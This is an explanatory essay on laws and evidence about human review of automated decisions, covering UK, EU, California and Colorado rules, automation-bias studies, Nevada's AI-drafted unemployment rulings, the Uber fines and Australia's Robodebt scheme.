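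Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament would then negotiate with the Council, and both would have to approve the result. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 still applies in its 2018 form, and a company that relies on the contract exception has to show why software needs to make the decision alone.

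## Newer laws on human review of automated decisions

While EU lawmakers argue over Article 22, other laws on automated decisions have started to apply or soon will. They differ mainly in when a person has to act. Some require a person's consent before software can decide, while others let people opt out beforehand or appeal an unfavorable decision. Only consent requirements protect people who do nothing, because a human has to decide unless they agree to let software do it.

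### Britain drops the general ban

The UK kept the EU's version of Article 22 after Brexit. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

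The rules apply to much the same decisions as before, those that have a legal or similarly significant effect and involve no meaningful human involvement. But for most personal data, an organisation no longer has to show that the person consented, that a contract made automation necessary or that a law authorised it. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

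Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Software alone can make decisions based on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides grounds and there is also a substantial public interest.

The change lets an insurer charge less for an automated assessment without showing that customers had a real choice, provided the assessment uses no sensitive data. A wider contract exception would do the same in the EU. The customer keeps the right to contest the result, but Articles 22A to 22D set no time limits for objections or responses, do not limit price differences and do not suspend the decision during a review. If a lender gave people only a week to object, the regulator or a court would have to decide whether it had really enabled them to contest the decision.

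Ministers can fill these gaps through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. They can also declare whether particular cases have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could narrow the right as easily as strengthen it.

Under an unusual exception, police and prosecutors can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Suspects get this review without asking, even if they never know about the decision, whereas ordinary customers must ask for one.

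### What the British regulator counts as human involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about automated decision-making, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that, as in the EU, a token human sign-off does not take a decision outside the rules. The draft also lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may significantly affect people's choices, so people could be able to contest a price set by software.

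Some decisions affect some people much more seriously than others. Freezing a bank account may be a nuisance for one customer but leave another unable to pay rent. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell these customers apart.

The same draft excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as declining a type of payment card. This exclusion is sensible for card payments, but if applied broadly it could cover many forms with preset outcomes, where a person's main complaint may be that the rule doesn't fit their case.

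Organisations may also misjudge whether their staff are involved enough in decisions. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Rejected applicants cannot tell from outside whether a person was meaningfully involved in their case.

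### California: an opt-out or a human appeal

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They cover decisions that provide or deny someone a service or opportunity in finance, housing, education, employment or health care, when made by businesses above certain thresholds. These thresholds include annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households, according to *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

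For the rules to apply, the technology must also replace human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As with Article 22, a business can avoid the rules by having a person meaningfully review its decisions.

A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the technology. The notice must explain the right to opt out and how the business will make decisions about people who opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has up to 15 business days to stop.

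The business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Appeals will usually be cheaper. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and its software refuses 2,000. Staff would have to assess 300 applications if 3% of all applicants opted out, but only 60 if 3% of the refused applicants appealed.

The appeal may suit many applicants too. Before the decision, they have to guess whether software will treat them worse than a person would, and most of those who opt out might have been approved anyway. Afterwards they know the result, and those who were refused have a reason to act. An appeal is less useful when time matters, as when someone is trying to rent a flat. Unlike a person deciding first, the reviewer also starts from a refusal.

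Job applicants may have no right to opt out or appeal. A business need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. A rejected applicant might want to contest whether the tool works or whether it discriminates, but the business makes the first judgement on both.

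California's privacy law generally forbids businesses from charging people more for using their privacy rights, unless the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data. A lender that charged applicants $30 more for opting out of automated decisions would probably struggle to use this exception, because the extra cost comes from staff time.

### Colorado: review after a bad outcome

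Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), was signed on 14 May and covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It requires an opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 law required an appeal with human review if that was technically feasible.

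The law applies in more cases than California's because the software need only "materially influence" a decision about matters such as a job, home, loan, insurance policy or public benefit, even if a human makes the decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request a review by a trained individual who considers the available evidence and does not default to the software's output.

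Several exemptions narrow these rights. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on their algorithms are automatically treated as complying with the act. The right to review does not apply to most hospitals and health insurers, except in employment decisions. A patient whose health insurer refuses a bill therefore gains little, although the act's list includes both health care and insurance.

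Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. Someone who asks for a review and hears nothing can complain, but the act gives them no new right to sue.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, would address several pressures that stop people from contesting decisions. Companies would have to accept requests at any time of day, with few steps. They could not charge for checking someone's identity or retaliate against people who used their rights. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person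 who did. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review.

A company would normally have 45 days to act on a request to correct data. With the 30 days allowed for the notice, a person might wait 75 days for a correction, not counting their own time to respond. The draft therefore also required companies to suspend the bad outcome, "where possible", while they corrected the data. For a tenant facing the end of a lease, the suspension could matter more than the review.

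Two examples show how "commercially reasonable" might work. If software wrongly leads a landlord not to renew a lease, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable, because housing is a basic need. If software refuses a shopper a store credit card, the reviewer can stop after checking that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was too low. The company has to prove that a review would be unreasonable, but it can cite its size and the cost of the review as evidence.

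The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the reviewer saw an output about the person and the outcome matched it, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This would make token review harder to hide. If a bank employee overturned only one of 200 refusals, the bank would need evidence, such as proof of independent review, to rebut the presumption for the other 199.

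Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with its own records, which a rejected applicant cannot see.

Crenshaw also wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The department offered only to focus its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start. According to the National Law Review, the new act made many of xAI's claims moot. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

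### The EU AI Act: an explanation without a review

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article also covers AI that helps judges, or people running alternative dispute resolution, to interpret facts and law, so a tool like the AI Arbitrator could be high-risk if arbitrators used it in the EU.

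Unlike GDPR Article 22, Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies even when a human makes the final decision. A bank therefore can't avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. But Article 86 gives the person only a right to an explanation, so any right to contest the decision must come from other law, such as consumer or employment law. Article 86 also sets no fee, response time or default, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it.

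The right to an explanation in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the act, moving the date for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the delay as part of a wider retreat from AI regulation. The delay concerns the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter. Someone could therefore argue that the right already applies, though a company could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification takes effect.

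### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a country misses this deadline, workers will usually find it hard to rely on the directive against a private company.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must give written reasons for such decisions by the day they take effect. They must also provide a contact person with the authority and training to discuss automated decisions, including those that software only supported. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct decisions that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The review rules do not apply to workers who count as business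 users under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own complaints process.

The drivers in the Uber case had to show that human involvement was only symbolic before Article 22 protected them. The directive prohibits software from closing an account by itself, although a court may still have to decide whether a human really made the decision.

### Price gaps, deadlines and silence

The laws regulate what companies tell people more than they regulate the burden of objecting. Platform workers have the clearest deadline for an answer, and Californians have the clearest protection against higher prices. In most cases, the software's decision stands if the person does nothing.

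| Law | Applies from | Limit on price gaps | Deadlines | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | None in these articles | None in these articles | The decision stands, though sensitive data may require consent |
| California's rules | 1 January 2027 | Higher prices for using privacy rights generally unlawful | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | Software decides |
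| Colorado's act | 1 January 2027 | None in the act; August draft rules forbid retaliation | 30 days for the notice; none in the act for the review | The decision stands |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Disputable; high-risk rules delayed to 2 December 2027 | None in Article 86 | None in Article 86 | No explanation under Article 86 |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | No adverse treatment for complaining | Two weeks to answer a request for review | The decision stands, but a human must decide on account closures |

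## How much a human review corrects

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Whether that works depends largely on how the organisation sets up the review.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence beyond the software's output, such as the parking rules for the street where a camera photographed a car. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the file instead of a summary, and the authority to change the outcome. Someone who made the first decision, or who works for the person who made it, has a reason to uphold it.

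Penalties for disagreeing with a recommendation, such as the threats of dismissal that UnitedHealth's customers allege, can undo all of this. Milder pressure may have the same effect. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons, a reviewer with a daily target will probably accept doubtful ones.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

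*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

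Whether advice comes from an AI or a person may not matter much. In another medical experiment, Gaube and colleagues wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made people less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's refusal may therefore also be misled when that refusal is wrong.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

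Training may help people reject incorrect AI advice without making them more likely to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice.

Motivation may explain some of the variation between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when professionals did something close to their real work. That is encouraging for trained reviewers, though Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias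 on a familiar task.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, people who contest a decision about unemployment benefits get a hearing before a referee, a state employee who hears the evidence and writes a ruling. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for software that drafts the ruling. The Nevada Independent reported at the time that the aim was to cut the work from an average of three hours to five minutes.

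The software receives the documents and a transcript of the hearing, compares them with the law, and recommends a result with reasons. The referee must sign the ruling before it takes effect. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes an account of the plan in which a referee who disagrees rewrites the draft and the agency investigates the discrepancy. Such investigations could improve the software, but they could also discourage referees from disagreeing if they create extra work.

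Nevada's referees have better evidence than many reviewers because they ran the hearing and questioned the witnesses, but they spend little time on the review. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an agency official said that the software took two minutes, that the referee took another three to five to check its work, and that a hearing could last five hours. A referee who checks a long case that quickly can't reread all the testimony and has to rely on memory.

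Published accounts of the system conflict. In May 2025, Route Fifty described it as already in use, and Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's own entry for an award, reported that it had cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still weeks away because the software had not been accurate enough. In staff tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, problems the director said the agency had fixed. The earlier figures may therefore describe tests. None of these accounts reports how often referees reject a draft, which is the most important figure here.

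The contract requires the software to produce draft decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees working alone got 5% of rulings wrong, they would have to correct half of those drafts, without introducing new errors, to be as accurate as they were before.

The agency could give them longer and still save time. By March 2026 its estimate for the human check had risen to between 10 and 30 minutes. Even a 30-minute check plus five minutes of drafting would take less than a fifth of the original three hours. But the software might save no time on a simple ruling that a referee can write in 10 minutes.

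A mistake that gets past the referee may be hard to undo. Pasquale cites experts who warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, which could leave a claimant stuck with factual errors that the software made and the referee approved.

### What the Amsterdam court wanted from Uber

The Uber drivers' case shows how much proof of human review a court may want. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that two employees of its risk team had to agree before it closed a driver's account. The lower court accepted this because the drivers had not disputed it, and Dutch civil courts treat undisputed statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

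On appeal in 2023, Uber's description was no longer enough. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, says that Uber did not show how its employees had influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers, or that anyone had contacted those drivers. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing the account. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved in that case and ruled against the driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver before making a final decision.

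The court therefore gave more weight to one conversation than to a rule that two employees must agree. A conversation doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has an open mind, but it can reveal facts the software didn't have, such as an innocent reason for an unusual route.

Two linked rulings concerned drivers' requests for information from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola about matters such as fraud scores and pay. The court largely granted the requests and rejected the companies' claims of trade secrecy. But in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions.

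In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and when it suspended or removed them over low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* places the incidents between 2018 and 2022 and notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

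### The case against requiring a human

Some scholars think that laws should stop treating a human reviewer as the main safeguard. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, flaws in how machines decide, and wider harm to society. Huq concluded that none of them justifies a general right, and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system whose error rate is acceptable by the standards of the best available technology and whose errors don't fall mainly on disadvantaged people.

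Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that adding human review even to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Appeals also correct errors unevenly. If software sets exam grades, students whose grades are too high won't complain, and wealthy parents may win increases their children don't deserve. Huq would rather have auditors or an ombudsman examine the whole system.

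In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and then blame front-line staff for its mistakes. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

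In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further and argues that lawmakers should compare people and machines on the same measures, including accuracy, consistency, speed and how easily others can trace their failures. Where the machine is better, Lobel thinks the law should sometimes require its use and even forbid people to intervene. One of Lobel's examples is that planes are allowed to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot.

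Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. As software improves, the AI will be better at more tasks.

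Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, and they seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

That last result is the main reason to keep human review available. A better model can't make up for a missing document, such as proof that an employer entered the wrong wages. Huq's audits could show that a system gets 2% of its cases wrong, but they would not find most of the people affected because they check only a sample. Appeals are compatible with Green's and Lobel's demand for evidence, since an agency can test its reviewers as well as its software.

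### Checking every decision and reviewing on request

In most of these experiments, the reviewer has little information that the software lacks. People who ask for a review can point to the mistake and bring new evidence. They also choose which decisions are reviewed, so the reviewer sees a higher proportion of errors.

The table compares the two approaches for 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. All the numbers are invented. In this example, staff who check every decision catch 40% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions. With reviews on request, 3% of people ask for one, and half of them are right that the decision was wrong. The reviewer corrects 80% of the errors in this group but wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions.

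| | Check every decision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 500 | 150 |
| Staff time | 833 hours, at 5 minutes each | 300 hours, at 1 hour each |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 120 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | 15 |
| Net reduction in errors | 105 | 105 |

Review on request achieves the same result in about a third of the time. But if only 0.3% of people asked for one, as with marketplace insurance, the net reduction would fall to about 10.

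Evidence for review on request comes mainly from overturn rates, which don't show how often the new outcome is right. No controlled experiment compares the two approaches on the same cases.

Reviewing decisions without waiting for a request can also work if qualified reviewers check only the refusals, as physicians did in the Texas part of Medicare's AI pilot.

### A second AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could read the full file in every case, which would be too expensive to do with staff. Fatigue and fear of contradicting a manager would not affect its decisions. Given how consistent AI models were in the experiments Posner described, a current model may well check many routine cases more accurately than a person would.

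The value of checking decisions with a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each get 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with 475 of the first model's 500 mistakes and wrongly dispute another 475 decisions. A person could then examine 950 cases instead of 10,000. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it will flag only 250 of the 500.

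Models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. An agency could reduce the overlap by using another developer's model, giving it the original documents and having it decide before it sees the first answer. The agency should also measure the remaining overlap by planting known errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists.

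The law limits how far an AI reviewer can replace a person. Article 22 guarantees human intervention when a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, and Colorado's August draft barred reviewers from using automated decision-making technology. A second AI can still flag doubtful decisions for a person to examine, even if nobody appeals. With the AI Arbitrator, by contrast, the human starts from the software's own analysis.

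Pasquale would object even to an accurate AI reviewer in most cases. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a red-light ticket backed by video, if the driver can appeal to a person. Otherwise, he argues, officials should think through the losing side's arguments themselves. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that held that a minister who had to consider people's submissions could not rely on a summary of them. By that standard, a second AI could check a Nevada draft against the transcript, but the referee would still have to work through the claimant's arguments before signing it.

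## Errors that stay hidden when few people contest

When software applies one rule to everyone, a single complaint can uncover a fault that affects thousands of people. But someone deciding whether to complain has little reason to think about the others.

Suppose a wrong setting overcharges 10,000 people by £40 each, and contesting takes £50 worth of time. Even someone certain to win is better off paying. If everyone pays, they lose £400,000 between them. If one person contested, and the operator then fixed the setting and refunded everyone, £50 worth of time would save the full £400,000, but that person would be £10 worse off than if they had paid.

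When nobody contests a faulty decision, the operator gets no report of the fault and no tribunal rules on it, so the next person affected has no ruling to cite. The lack of complaints also makes the system look accurate. In Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the organisers of a 2024 workshop on government AI urged agencies to see challenges as useful to them too, because one challenge can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run.

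### Counting the errors nobody contests

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, people contest 1% of them, and reviewers overturn half of those, correcting 5,000 decisions. If 5% of the 990,000 uncontested decisions are also wrong, 49,500 errors remain uncorrected.

An operator who counted only overturned decisions would report an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5.45%. Making it harder to complain could lower the reported rate without improving the software. If the contest rate fell to 0.5% and reviewers still overturned half of the contested decisions, the reported rate would halve. As with Medicare Advantage denials, the overturn rate doesn't measure errors in the decisions nobody contested.

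The operator can estimate the missing number by checking a random sample of uncontested cases. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of decisions that are wrong and n is the number of cases checked. For 1,000 cases and an error rate of 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so between 3.6% and 6.4% of the uncontested decisions are probably wrong, or roughly 36,000 to 63,000 people's cases. If each check takes an hour, the audit takes 1,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review the 10,000 contested decisions at the same pace.

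Random audits often miss rare faults. If a wrong setting affects 500 of a million decisions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 39% chance of including any of them. But if five of the 500 people affected complain about the same street or employer, someone who reads the complaints together may spot the pattern.

Auditors who check only whether the software followed its instructions will also miss a fault in the instructions, which was the main problem with Robodebt.

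### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. People's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the software took their annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported.

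A student might earn $13,000 between July and December, then claim benefits from January to June while earning nothing. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the software would assume earnings of $500 in every fortnight, and the student would appear to have hidden $500 a fortnight for six months. An analysis of government data published by Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, showed that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year.

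The department then asked the person to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it treated the difference as real and demanded repayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). This left the person to disprove a debt that the department had not established. Some of the debts dated back to 2010–11, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. One recipient told a Senate committee that they had supplied payslips and it made no difference, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2022).

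In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

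### Rulings that other debtors never saw

Some people contested their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The later royal commission counted 424 tribunal decisions that found averaging wrong, according to the minister Bill Shorten in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, and 114 that accepted it, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department therefore lost on averaging in nearly four out of five of these decisions, but the 424 losses amounted to only about one for every 1,000 people it pursued.

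Other debtors could not learn from these wins. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by Justice Kyrou, explains that the tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to a second level, which usually published its decisions. But the department did not appeal the 2017 rulings in which tribunal member Terry Carney rejected income averaging, or similar rulings that followed, and it continued to average other people's incomes.

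Not everyone responsible for these decisions had read them. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Reading them at half an hour each would take about 6,500 hours, or roughly four people working full-time, but complaints can't work as error reports if nobody has that job.

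An outside investigation also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

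### Test cases that ended early

Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), the department dropped the debt after receiving legal advice, which avoided a ruling on averaging. A parliamentary speech in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice* quotes the advice, which gave Masterton good prospects and warned of wider legal risks. According to the speech, the government had recalculated debts to zero 76 other times when people went to court.

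The department had a strong financial reason to do this. The average debt was about $4,000, while a ruling against averaging threatened about $1.76 billion in debts. Even a 1% chance of such a ruling meant an expected loss of up to $17.6 million. Cancelling a debt was right for a person who didn't owe it, but the department caused harm by continuing to demand money from everyone else on the same basis.

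In Deanna Amato's test case, the Federal Court ordered in November 2019, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. BTW Media points out that the order did not follow a contested trial of the whole scheme. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had already told the government in September that aspects of averaging broke the law. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, about three years after the tribunal began to question them.

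### Refunds, the royal commission and compensation

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government took some of the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In 2020 it reduced the remaining debts to zero and promised refunds, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about $112 million.

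The former judge Catherine Holmes then led a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, into the scheme. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the Australian Government quoted that phrase when it accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that contained significant legal conclusions, and that departments bring such decisions to senior officials' attention.

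The inquiry also made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The total cost to the government is now more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), compared with the $1.7 billion it had hoped to save.

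People from whom the government recovered an averaged debt can generally choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says that Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start the individually assessed ones in mid-2028.

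Compensation also depends on people responding. About 125,000 people registered, equivalent to 29% of those the government had pursued. Any money left in the compensation fund will go back to the government.

The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people. Withnell had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

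### The case against settlement

In *Against Settlement* (1984), the law professor Owen Fiss criticised the growing enthusiasm for settling lawsuits. He compared settlement to plea bargaining, because people often consent under pressure. A poorer party may be unable to predict the result of a trial, need the money at once, or be unable to afford the case.

Fiss also thought that courts do more than end disputes. Judges are public officials who interpret the law, and they can't do that if the parties settle first. Fiss did not want to force anyone to litigate, but argued that when people settle, "society gets less than what appears". In Masterton's case, for example, the debtor escaped the debt but other debtors got no ruling.

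Galanter (2004), in *The Vanishing Trial*, found that the share of American federal civil cases ending in trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, found a share of 0.86% for cases filed in the 2010s. But they argue that counting trials understates what courts do, because judges decided more than 60% of civil cases filed between 1980 and 2019 through dismissals and judgments before trial. These pretrial rulings are less reassuring for automated decisions, which a judge sees only if someone contests them.

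### Why most disputes may not need a judge

Settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial and the public the cost of a court. It may also do little harm to the law if the cases that settle are the easy ones. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presents a model in which each side estimates how the court would rule. When a case is clearly strong or weak, their estimates are similar, so they settle. In close cases their estimates are more likely to differ, and some of those cases go to trial. If the two sides have equal amounts at stake and predict results very accurately, plaintiffs should win about half the trials.

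Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, found strong support for the claim that tried cases are an unrepresentative sample, but only modest support for the 50% prediction. The sample can be unrepresentative in either direction. In one study, experts reviewed American medical malpractice claims and found that 10% of those involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. In thirteenth-century England, judges began taking jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found defendants guilty in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of those that had not settled.

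### When one system makes every decision

Priest and Klein's point about unrepresentative samples applies fully to automated decisions. But their model gives less reason to think that uncontested decisions are sound, because it assumes that both sides can judge the strength of a case and bargain over it. Many Robodebt debtors didn't know that income averaging was unlawful or that other people had already won.

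Each debtor also had only one debt at stake, while a ruling for that debtor threatened the whole scheme. An organisation in that position has reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Galanter described this advantage of frequent litigants in 1974. If the organisation does this for years, the published rulings will tend to favour it.

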